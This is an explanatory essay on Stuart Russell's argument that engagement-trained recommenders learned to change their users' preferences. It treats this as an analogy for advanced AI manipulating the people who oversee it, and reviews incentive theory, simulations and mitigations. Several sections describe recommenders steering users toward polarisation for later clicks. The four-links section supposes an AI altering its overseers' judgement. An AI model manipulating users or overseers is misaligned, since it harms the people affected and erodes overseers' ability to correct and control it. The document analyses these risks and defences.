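# Social-media recommenders as an analogy for advanced AI manipulating its overseers

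## The argument that feeds have already changed their users

Social-media companies use software called recommenders to choose which posts, videos or articles each user sees. The stream of items a recommender produces is called a feed. Since the late 2010s, several AI researchers have pointed to recommenders as an early case of a wider danger. They argue that software built only to get clicks learned to get more of them by changing its users, and that more capable AI will do the same to the people who oversee it. The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI.

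### How a feed learns what to show

Recommenders use data about their users to pick items that should raise a score. The score is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) lists the usual data: what a user has interacted with or posted about, and details such as age, job, location and marital status.

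Engagement is an uncertain guide to what people want. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a person whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks, this person reads and watches everything about the disease. The results are reassuring and the person loses interest, but the feed may keep showing content about it. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time alone is not a reliable way to distinguish these reasons.

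A system's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. "After three cricket clips watched to the end, show a fourth" could be one small piece of a feed's policy, though in practice the rule is stored in many learned numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that raises the total reward over a series of actions. An app learns this way if it tries different patterns of notifications, counts how often its user opens it over the following month, and repeats the patterns that led to the most opens.

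A recommender's choices depend heavily on how far ahead its training counts views. Suppose a video service can show a woman either a funny clip, which she has a 90 per cent chance of watching, or the first episode of a long series, which she has only a 20 per cent chance of watching. If she watches the episode, she will come back for another on forty evenings when she would otherwise have stayed away. Myopic training credits each choice only with its immediate score, so it favours the clip, by 0.9 expected views to 0.2. Long-horizon training adds up the scores over many future steps, so it favours the episode, which is then worth 0.2 × 41, or 8.2 expected views.

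The woman in this example may not have changed. Perhaps she always had a taste for such series and had never come across one. Russell's argument is about preference shifts, which are changes in what users want or respond to, as distinct from changes in what they are shown.

The argument is also about overseers, the people or groups responsible for judging, correcting or stopping an AI system. One example is an editor who reads a program's translations before publication, sends back the bad ones and can stop using the program.

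### The passage in *Human Compatible*

Russell set out the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on keeping control of AI. A company sets its algorithm to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item in the feed. Russell says the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find out what users like and send them that. The feed can send a more predictable user items that he is likely to click on, which brings in more money.

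A small example shows how changing a user might increase clicks. Suppose a man clicks on half of the political items he sees, and nothing in his history indicates which half. Whatever the feed sends him, its click rate is 50 per cent. Now suppose that months of one-sided material turn him into someone who clicks on nine out of ten attacks on a particular party and on little else. The feed can raise its click rate to 90 per cent by sending him only those attacks. The gain depends on there being something he reliably clicks on. A man who has given up on the app and never clicks is perfectly predictable too, but the company gains nothing from him.

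Russell then turns to politics, writing that people with more extreme views tend to be more predictable in what they will click on. The rest of the passage depends on this claim about people. Without it, there would be no particular reason to expect a feed that makes its users more predictable to produce extremists rather than, for example, cooking enthusiasts.

The next step comes from reinforcement learning theory. The algorithm learns to change the state of its environment in ways that raise its reward. A chess program, for example, learns to move towards positions from which it tends to win. For a feed, the environment is the user's mind, and nothing in the mathematics rules out changing a person in the same way.

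Russell says the consequences of this include a revival of fascism and the breakdown of the social contract on which democracies rest, and he thinks NATO and the European Union could break down too. "Not bad for a few lines of code", he adds, while granting that some humans helped. He infers these effects from the algorithm's objective, and the passage contains no measurement of how much any feed has changed any user. He ends by asking the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

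### How Russell has restated it

Russell had already made the argument in 2018, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* episode. He said that the feed drives people to "the nearest extreme or the nearest predictable point", so they need not end up at an extreme. He was also milder about politics, saying there was a "reasonable argument" that the process, among other things, was contributing to the destruction of democracy. He complained mainly that nobody had asked for any evidence of safety before companies applied click-through optimisation to billions of people, whereas drug companies must pass staged trials before they sell a pill to millions.

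Three years later his tone was firmer. *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (Davis, 2021), a *Guardian* report, quotes him as saying of the danger from machines that "it's something that's unfolding now". He argued from the example of feeds that a machine can pose a serious risk without being more intelligent than humans in every respect, as long as it has a great deal of control over what people read and watch.

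Russell's most careful statement is in an interview that the World Economic Forum (2022) published in June. Asked how AI drives polarisation, he said that nobody outside the companies knows. He said the facts lie in records of trillions of clicks, swipes and likes a week, which even Facebook's own oversight board could not see. He called an analysis of some data sets "suggestive", but would not call it conclusive. He then said that the algorithms have learnt to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built".

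The argument depends heavily on that condition. A mathematical model can show that a policy with certain powers and a certain reward would learn to change its users, but we need evidence about a particular company to know whether its feed has those powers and whether engineers trained it on that reward. The 2019 passage omits this caveat, so readers who know the argument only from the book have seen a more confident version than its author was willing to defend three years later.

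In the same World Economic Forum interview, Russell said that the algorithm has no concept of human beings. It treats a person as "simply a click history", perhaps the last hundred or thousand items and whether the person clicked each one. The policy uses this history to select the next item, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the long-term rate of clicking. Each nudge does little, but Russell said that hundreds a day can change a person a great deal. He compared the process to a trip to San Francisco, which begins with getting out of a chair. He thought the polarisation was a by-product that the companies had not intended, though their revenue gave them good reason to leave the algorithm alone. He also blamed the clickbait and disinformation trades outside the companies for exploiting the process for their own ends.

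His wording shifted slightly as he spoke. At one point he said the feed makes people "more susceptible" to clicking on whatever comes next, and a few minutes later he was again saying it makes them "more predictable". Susceptible users click more, which is different from their clicks being easier to forecast. Extreme opinions are a third effect, which may or may not accompany either, so a study that finds one of these effects in users has not shown the other two.

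Russell then said that future algorithms could be much more effective at changing people if they know that people exist and have minds with particular weaknesses. He called it something like a paradox that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". He also described changing people's preferences as a failure mode of any AI system that tries to satisfy them, since the system can alter people until they want what they already have. Forbidding all influence would not help, he said, because reading the *Financial Times* also changes a person's preferences, and users who acquire new opinions generally believe the new ones are right.

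getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, a summary of an undated interview with Russell, drops the caution of 2022. It presents the drift of users towards extremes as a mathematical result: hard optimisation of an incomplete objective pushes whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. But a result of that kind holds for variables that the optimiser can actually move. It cannot establish that a feed is able to move a voter's opinions, which is the point in dispute.

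In his 2026 interviews, Russell has taken his examples from chatbots. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February podcast, reports that he called sycophancy, the constant praise of a user's questions and ideas, one of the key facilitators of delusion and psychosis. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that in October he called perfect alignment between machines and people an unattainable goal and warned against fixing a powerful system's objective in advance. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that in November he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that developers train chatbots to please, so users may hear what they want to hear even when it is false.

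These newer cases are less like the 2019 argument than they seem. In that argument, the recommender earns more reward because it has changed the user. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer flattery, training will produce flattery without rewarding any later change in the user, so a delusion that follows is a side effect.

### A forerunner and the popular versions

Two years before the book, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, described the feed as a reinforcement learning problem. The state includes an estimate of the user's mental condition, the action is a choice of content, and the reward is whatever the company earns from. They sort manipulation by how well the target can see through it, with the example of a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy more, put up advertisements of people enjoying drinks, or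 hand out free snacks that are heavily salted. A feed that sells energy drinks might do the equivalent of salting the snacks by showing a student material that wears her out or gradually disturbing her sleep.

Albanie and colleagues based their argument on what such a system could discover. To show that learning programs find unexpected tricks, they cited an Atari boxing program that won by trapping its opponent in a corner. Their closest real case was a group of companies that found by trial and error in 2016 that fake political stories drew clicks, but people made that discovery without a learning algorithm. The three were writing about the next generation of feeds, although they thought existing techniques were sufficient. They did not discuss predictability, and their argument requires only that a user be tired or lonely.

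The public knows a looser version of this argument, mostly through Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. In *Optimizing for Engagement*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Harris (2019) said that persuasive technology directs the attention of two billion people every day and so shapes what they believe is true. He and Aza Raskin, a fellow co-founder of the centre, extended the argument to AI in a 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which described social media as humanity's first contact with AI. Harris's record on social media later served as a credential when he warned of uncontrollable AI in *AI Expert* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of CEO. According to Cockatoo's transcript, he was introduced there as the man who correctly predicted social media's dangers.

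Others in this camp blame business incentives. Rosenstein (2026), who helped create the like button, argues in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* that it went wrong because addiction is more profitable than connection, and that AI will likewise do whatever the economy rewards. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, also expects the incentives of for-profit companies to cause harm, with higher stakes than before. This version is easier to believe than Russell's because it doesn't require an algorithm that has learned to change people. It also proves less, because it gives a reason to expect that companies will let AI products harm their customers but doesn't show whether an AI system would manipulate the people who supervise it.

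In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) recall that early recommenders were optimized for clicks, views and likes. Platforms later saw how far these diverge from users' longer-term interests, and many moved to measures of long-term value, though most of those measures still count retention or sustained engagement. Denton and colleagues fear that developers of generative AI are repeating the early mistake by training their models largely on people's immediate ratings. They want training to take account of users' well-being over months and years.

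Denton and colleagues call most recommenders myopic, meaning that these systems neglect people's long-term welfare. A feed trained to maximise retention over six months is myopic in this sense, even though its training is technically long-horizon. By Russell's reasoning, such a feed is more worrying than a short-horizon one, because changing a user can increase a feed's training reward only if the training counts what that user does later. Lengthening the horizon while still measuring engagement could therefore make matters worse.

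### The four links

Taken apart, the argument has four links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Changing a user can raise the score. This is a claim about incentives, which formal analysis and simulation can test without any data from a real platform.
2. Companies train their deployed feeds in ways that find this out. Russell's account of 2022 takes it for granted that feeds maximise clicks over the long term. If the training is myopic, the incentive may exist with nothing in the system to discover it, unless some slower process of testing and selection does so.
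3. Feeds have in fact changed people, towards predictability and extreme views. Only studies of real users can show this, and they have to separate a changed user from a changed selection of posts.
4. The same will happen, more strongly, between advanced AI and its overseers. For a feed, the user's clicks are the score. For an AI system trained on human approval, the overseer's judgement takes their place, so a changed overseer could be worth as much to it as a changed user is to a feed.

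Russell's words support the last of these less directly than the others. In the 2019 passage, he asks readers to imagine a cleverer algorithm but does not mention supervisors. The connection to supervisors comes from his wider work, which he described to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) as a search for ways to permanently keep power over entities that will become more powerful than humans. A system that can change what its overseers want or notice has weakened their power over it, even if it disobeys no one.

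Some of the links could be true even if others are false. Feeds could have made people more extreme even if link 2 is false, because extreme material gets clicks today and people's views shift as they read it. That would be bad for the users, but it would not be an example of a machine learning to change people for a later reward. Link 4 could be true even if feeds never changed anyone's politics, because an advanced system would have far more to work with than a list of clicks. Feeds would then not be a precedent for link 4.

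## How changing a user can raise an engagement score

A post can bring a company clicks directly, when the user clicks on it. The post may also change his opinions, tastes or mood, so that he clicks more often on what the feed shows him in the following weeks. Link 1 of Russell's argument is that these later clicks can make changing a user worthwhile, even if the company loses some clicks now.

### The path from a post to a later click

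Researchers map such effects with causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines one as a network of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for something the system chooses, a utility node for the score its designers want to raise, and a structure node for anything else in the situation. An arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the node it starts from directly affects the node it points to.

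In the diagram of a feed, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the user's clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks. There is also an indirect path, with one arrow from the posts to the user's opinions after reading them and another from those opinions to the clicks. Russell worries about this indirect path, where posts affect clicks by changing the user's opinions.

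Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X when controlling X would change the expected score, apart from the decision's other effects. The test is to imagine a user who sees the posts the feed would normally choose but holds the opinions that some other posts would have given him. The feed has an incentive over his opinions if his expected clicks would then differ from usual, for every policy that maximises clicks. In symbols, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the score and X_d is the value X would take if the decision were d.

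The paper then proves a theorem that makes the check much easier. A diagram admits an incentive over X if and only if arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the utility. The opinions a user holds after reading the posts meet this condition. The opinions he held before he opened the app also affect his clicks, and a company would gain if it could alter them, but they fail the condition because no post can affect what he thought before he read it.

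"Admits" here means only that at least one set of numbers fits the diagram and produces an incentive. With other numbers, the posts might have no effect on opinions, or might make the user click less. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know what affects what. The arrow from posts to opinions is therefore an assumption that only studies of people can support.

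A system can have such an incentive without representing opinions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A user's next click therefore depends partly on interests that the click record doesn't capture, and the articles shown may change those interests. Training rewards whatever sequence of articles leads to more clicks, whether or not anything in the software represents an interest in politics. This fits Russell's remark that the algorithm treats a person as a click history.

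An incentive can exist without a system acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually shows the behaviour. Suppose a feed is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, and some users' clicks are harder to predict than others'. An incentive to drive those users away is then present. Myopic training hides it because such training ignores which users return the next day. Even a learner to which the incentive is revealed may not pursue it, perhaps because working out which posts drive people away is too hard, or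 because learning to predict clicks better raises the score more.

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for the last step, which imagines running the same training process in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want. If the resulting policy would make a different recommendation in at least one situation, the real policy exploits its influence over users. A change in users alone doesn't show exploitation, because a feed can change people a great deal while making the same recommendations it would have made if trained in the imaginary world.

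To remove a feed's incentive to change a user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with his original opinions. Changing his opinions should then no longer raise the feed's reward. Such a model is difficult to build because engineers commonly train click predictors on records of past users, whose behaviour already includes the effects of earlier recommendations. *Discovering Agents* (2022) treats a feed as influencing people in a goal-directed way if its behaviour would adapt to a change in how recommendations affect them. On one plausible reading, a feed that uses a predictor of this common kind meets that condition. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a model that is never updated serves users badly when they develop a new interest on their own.

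### When it pays to change someone

A small example shows what the incentive depends on. A feed will show a man ten items. He clicks on topic A with probability 0.4 and on topic B with probability 0.1, and each B item he sees permanently raises his probability of clicking on A by 0.1. Topic A might be articles that favour his own party, and topic B articles from the other side, which irritate him and make him keener to read articles from his own side.

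If all ten items are about A, the expected number of clicks is 4.0. If the first three are about B, they bring only 0.3 expected clicks, but the user then clicks on each A item with probability 0.7. The remaining seven items, all about A, therefore bring 4.9, for a total of 5.2.

| B items shown first | Expected clicks on B | Chance of a click on each later A item | Expected clicks on A | Total |
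|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

A myopic system never shows B, because at every step it compares A's 0.4 with B's 0.1 and picks A. The man therefore stays as he was. Long-horizon training credits a B item with the extra clicks that follow it, so it can find the plan that gets more clicks overall.

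Showing the first B item instead of an A item loses 0.3 clicks, the difference between 0.4 and 0.1. This raises the total only if the number of steps left, multiplied by the rise per item, is more than 0.3. With nine steps left and a rise of 0.1, the gain is 0.9. Each later B item loses more clicks, because the A item it replaces would have gotten more, and gains fewer, because fewer steps remain. The fourth loses 0.6 and gains 0.6, so three and four B items give the same total.

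The result depends heavily on the size of the effect. If each B item raised the man's probability of clicking on A by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the feed would need more than 30 later steps to recover the 0.3 clicks. Over ten steps, even a system that planned perfectly would show him only A. The effect also has to last. If the rise is 0.1 at the next step but halves with every step after that, the extra clicks can never add up to more than 0.2, so showing the B item reduces his total clicks however long he stays on the app.

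Engineers usually make a long-horizon system count later rewards slightly less than immediate ones, by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, all later steps together count as much as 9 immediate ones, and with a factor of 0.99 they count as much as 99. If showing the B item produces a lasting rise of 0.01 clicks per item, that rise adds 0.09 clicks to the score at 0.9 and 0.99 clicks at 0.99. Changing this man therefore lowers the total score of a feed that uses the first factor and raises that of a feed that uses the second, though both feeds count as long-horizon.

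A small effect is also hard to learn from noisy clicks. With a rise of 0.01 and 41 steps, showing one B item followed by forty A items gives 16.5 expected clicks, compared with 16.4 for showing only A. Chance alone typically changes one user's total by about 3 clicks, so an experimenter would need roughly 15,000 users on each plan to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large platform has that many users, but a learner that sees few users, or can't connect clicks with what people saw forty items earlier, would miss the incentive even though it exists.

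The horizon would not matter if the A items, rather than the B items, made the man keener on A. Both systems would then show him A all the time, and his taste for it would grow equally under either. Under the myopic system, this change would be purely a side effect of showing him what he already clicks on. In the original example, only a system that counts later clicks has a reason to give up early clicks by starting with B items, which he rarely wants.

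### Predictable users and profitable users

A feed that maximises clicks gains only in some cases from making people more predictable, which Russell said feeds do. For example, one woman might click on topic A with probability 0.9 and on topic B with probability 0.1, while another clicks on each with probability 0.5. If the feed picked topics at random, both women would click half the time. A feed that can choose the topic gets 0.9 clicks per item from the first woman, by showing her only A, and 0.5 from the second.

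But a third woman, who clicks on both topics with probability 0.95, gives a click-maximiser more clicks than either of the other two, although she has no leaning towards A or B. The clicks it can get from a user depend on the highest click probability it can find among the available items.

A user can become less predictable while clicking more. In the worked example, the first B item raises the man's chance of clicking on A from 0.4 to 0.5. This makes him more profitable, but it also makes his clicks on A harder to forecast, because uncertainty is greatest at 0.5.

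A company that scores its feed by how accurately it predicts clicks has a direct reason to prefer predictable users, even those who never click and so bring in no revenue. If it scores the feed by the number of clicks instead, it has a reason to prefer predictable users only if predictability leads to more clicks. The best-known simulations of this problem differ in which of these scores they use.

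### Selection among short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues asked whether a recommender with myopic training could still exploit its influence on users. They suspected that the outer loop of training, which selects among learners, could cause this. In population-based training, several learners train in parallel, and the process regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Even if the individual learners aren't optimising for the future, selection favours those that have done well over time, including any that happen to have made their own later task easier.

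The researchers first built simple tests that make it easy to spot a learner pursuing a hidden incentive. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but loses a full point at the next, so always defecting averages minus half a point per step, while always cooperating averages zero. The researchers trained the learners on immediate reward only, so defecting was the intended behaviour. Without an outer loop, the basic learners almost always defected. With population-based training as the outer loop, large populations often cooperated, especially when the intervals between rounds of selection were short.

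This can also happen without an outer loop. The researchers tried Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They gave the learner no credit for future rewards and did not select among learners. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled into cooperating most of the time, though only after they had given it a particular starting memory. Because such a learner mostly repeats its last action, it cooperates mostly on steps that follow cooperation. Those steps bring higher rewards, so it overestimates the value of cooperating at a single step.

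The simulated news service has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which article the user will choose and displays its top prediction. That type of user then becomes more likely to return, in proportion to its interest in the displayed article, and also becomes more interested in that type of article. Twenty small neural networks each served their own copy of this population. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, in which copies of the most accurate networks replaced the least accurate every ten steps, and 20 trials without it, using matching random seeds.

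Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically accounted for nearly all visits. Part of the extra drift could come from better predictions, since accurate networks show people more of what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks at equal levels of accuracy. The networks with selection caused less drift than the others below 60 per cent accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly accurate networks could benefit from the incentive.

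This is evidence that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that myopic training would have hidden. It is much weaker evidence about real users, because the researchers wrote the drift into the simulation's rules. Showing any user an article on a topic always raises their interest in that topic, however bad the article. The researchers say that the shift occurs "by construction" and that their experiments test how much selection increases it. The pattern also held only when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. Since the score was accuracy, the simulation rewarded predictability directly. Population-based training also copies the winners' learned parameters, which gives it more power over the result than most outer loops have. Link 2 covers how closely a company's own testing resembles population-based training.

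Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through the different copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its situation later will have moved on before the benefit arrives. Another learner collects the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that gave up the reward. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news service, the copies of the population grew apart, so that a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in another, and swapping had no significant effect on the drift that came with selection.

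Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the news simulation with 100 random seeds and found that context swapping could eventually increase drift. At first, swapping slowed the drift because it slowed learning. Later, the variety of environments made the networks more accurate, and they caused more drift than networks without swapping.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer a remedy that leaves the learners in place and changes the scores used to select among them. One version gives each network the score it would have earned if users' interests had stayed at their starting values, so the network gains nothing by changing those interests. Another uses the interests that users would have developed under random recommendations. Each version reduced the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

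None of them stopped the simulated users from changing. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them, because the simulation's rules make people like whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues call such an environment unstable, meaning that behaviour can do harm there even without an incentive behind it. They hypothesise that real political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are influenced from many directions. If so, removing a recommender's incentive to change users would provide much of the protection they need, but if real people are more like the simulated ones, a feed could change them even without that incentive.

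### Thirty political articles

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans is closer to Russell's original story, because it uses long-horizon reinforcement learning and counts clicks. A recommender offers a user 30 articles, one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only data are how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked.

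The population has five users. The "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other sources. The "moderate left" user starts at 30 per cent for the left, 25 for the centre and 10 for the right. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist starts at 40 per cent for the centre and 20 for each side. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies his chance of clicking on his own side's articles by a "polarisation factor" that averages more than one. The researchers capped every probability at 75 per cent because they thought a user who clicked on everything from his own side would be unrealistic.

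They trained the recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so that a click at the end of the sequence counted almost as much as one at the start. They chose the simple, non-neural version because it provably converges on the best policy. If the recommender had not polarised users, they could then have concluded that polarising users did not increase clicks. With a neural network, the same result might have meant only that training had failed to find the strategy.

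The learned policy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed left-wing users mainly centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses revealed their leaning. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the same to right-wing users with left and right swapped. With the centrist, the policy followed his initial preferences, as one would expect, because the polarisation rule did not apply to him. The same phases appeared when the researchers tried the trained policy on new users with more extreme or unusual starting preferences.

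The middle phase is the sacrifice from the worked example. A left-wing user clicks on perhaps one right-wing article in ten, so a policy that treated his tastes as fixed would be unlikely to show him several in a row. For the strong left user, thirty left-wing articles at his initial 40 per cent click rate would bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise his click rate to the 75 per cent ceiling, they would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

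Yet a much cruder policy earned a cumulative reward similar to that of the learned policy. It recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs kept converging on the polarising strategy although a policy without it could earn nearly as much. More reassuringly, if the advantage of deliberate polarisation is this small, a company could forbid it and lose little engagement. But the cruder policy also polarises partisan users. About three of its ten random articles come from the side such a user opposes, and each of them polarises him a little.

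The simulation shows that ordinary reinforcement learning will find and use a polarising effect when one exists and is large enough. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into the simulation, basing it on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. They describe their model as greatly simplified. In it, no article persuades anyone, no user tires of politics or leaves the app, and nothing outside the feed affects what users think. They recommend future work with longer sequences, a wider range of sources and users whose interests also change for outside reasons.

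### Preferences on a circle

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted to measure how far a feed would change its users, and to do so before a company deployed it. Russell is a co-author, and the paper's simulation is probably one of the mathematical models he had in mind in his 2022 interview.

In the model, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, from 0° to 360°, and so is each item of content. Engagement is high when the two point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. All the users begin near 130°. At each step the recommender offers a mix of content, the user picks an item, and the user's preference may shift. The rule for the shift comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users expect future feeds to resemble the present one, and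 tend to move towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy.

The simulation also assumes that users choose less randomly when their preferences lie around 80° or 270°, and least randomly around 270°. Users who choose less randomly pick items closer to their preferences, and so produce more engagement. Russell's claim that more predictable people are worth more to a feed is therefore true in this simulation by design. Carroll and colleagues wanted to show the incentive to change users, and they say they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learning system would act on it. They add that not all real settings will have this property.

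They used the same learning method to train one recommender myopically and another with a discount factor of 0.99. The long-horizon recommender drove users far from where they had started and gathered them tightly in one region of predictable behaviour. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less. With a random feed, users drifted loosely towards the other region. Average engagement over a run was 5.71 for the myopic recommender and 7.49 for the long-horizon one, which is 31 per cent higher.

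Engagement cannot show whether users were better off, because it depends on what each user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues therefore also valued each item by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences he would have developed under a random feed, which they call his natural preferences. To penalize shifting users, they add these two values to the reward, each with the same weight as engagement. A recommender then gets the most reward for items that the user values now, would have valued at the start, and would have valued after a random feed.

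| Training | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system had the highest engagement and the lowest value by both other measures. Its users ended up happily choosing items that, on balance, would have been worth nothing to them before their preferences changed. With the penalty, long-horizon training kept users much closer to their starting and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30 per cent that a company dependent on engagement would notice. The lower score was also 8 per cent below that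 of the plain myopic system.

The penalty depends on a judgement about which changes are acceptable. A random feed is only a rough substitute for having no recommender, and the method will also penalise changes that a user would welcome, such as learning to enjoy a kind of music he had never heard. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

A real company could not look up its users' true preferences as the simulation allows, so the researchers trained a neural network on what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to estimate how preferences would change under a new recommender. The estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon systems in the correct order, but they made the unpenalised system look safer than it was, giving it a combined value of 8.91 when the true value was 6.33. An audit using this method could therefore identify the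 worse of two feeds and still understate how much it changes users' preferences.

### Simulated users with memories

In all of these simulations, the researchers specified a formula for how people change, and the learning algorithm found a way to exploit it. More recent simulations replace the formula with a large language model that simulates the user. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a base profile, drawn from a history that predates the simulation, and a second profile that changes from stage to stage. In each cycle, the user picks items from the recommender's lists, and the software stores every interaction. From time to time, the language model uses the full record to revise the changing profile.

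When a language model simulates the users, researchers don't have to decide in advance that each article on a topic raises interest in it by a fixed amount. These users would therefore be a harder test for link 1 if researchers used them to compare myopic with long-horizon training. But the way they change would still depend on assumptions, now built into the language model, which are harder to inspect than a formula.

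In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) doubt that current simulated users of this type are good enough, because these users respond realistically in the short term but miss the fatigue, moods and shifting preferences underneath. Their simulator tracks such hidden states, calibrates them with real interaction logs, and matches the logs more closely than simulators that rely on prompts alone. Even a close match to behaviour leaves some doubt about the preferences behind it, because different preferences can lead to exactly the same choices, as Carroll and colleagues point out. By the break-even rule, whether a feed gains by changing a user depends on how much each item shifts them and how long the shift lasts, and a simulator that is realistic only in the short term could get both wrong.

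## What deployed feeds are trained to do

Link 2 of the argument is that companies train their feeds in ways that would discover any gain from changing users. Russell assumed this in 2022, when he described feeds as maximising the long-term click rate. The papers and code that platforms have published mostly describe training for shorter-term goals, though there are exceptions.

### From candidate posts to a finished feed

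The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) explained why feeds focus on short-term engagement in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may want advertising revenue and users who keep coming back, but it has no good way to measure how showing one post to one person affects either. Engagement gives engineers feedback on every post. Almost every social-media platform therefore ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them.

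Platforms train their feeds to maximise different measures of engagement. YouTube maximised click-through until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because click-through had encouraged clickbait thumbnails. In 2018 Facebook introduced "meaningful social interactions", a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. *Human Compatible* describes a click-maximising feed, which was out of date for both companies by the time the book appeared. Russell's argument works just as well with watch time or comments as with clicks, and the choice of measure matters much less than how far ahead the feed is trained to maximise it.

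A later Knight First Amendment Institute paper finds the same three stages on all the platforms it reviews: selecting candidate posts, ranking them and assembling the feed. In May, X (2026) published a more detailed description of these stages with its code.

1. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. It also searches the rest of the site for posts that match the user's past engagement.
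2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. A neural network takes the user's history of likes, replies and other actions and estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in 15 different ways. Eleven are welcome, such as liking the post or following its author. The other four are marking it "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post.
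4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In symbols, the score is Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ), with negative weights for the four unwelcome actions.
5. Further rules lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjust those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The software then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and makes a last check for spam, violence and the like.

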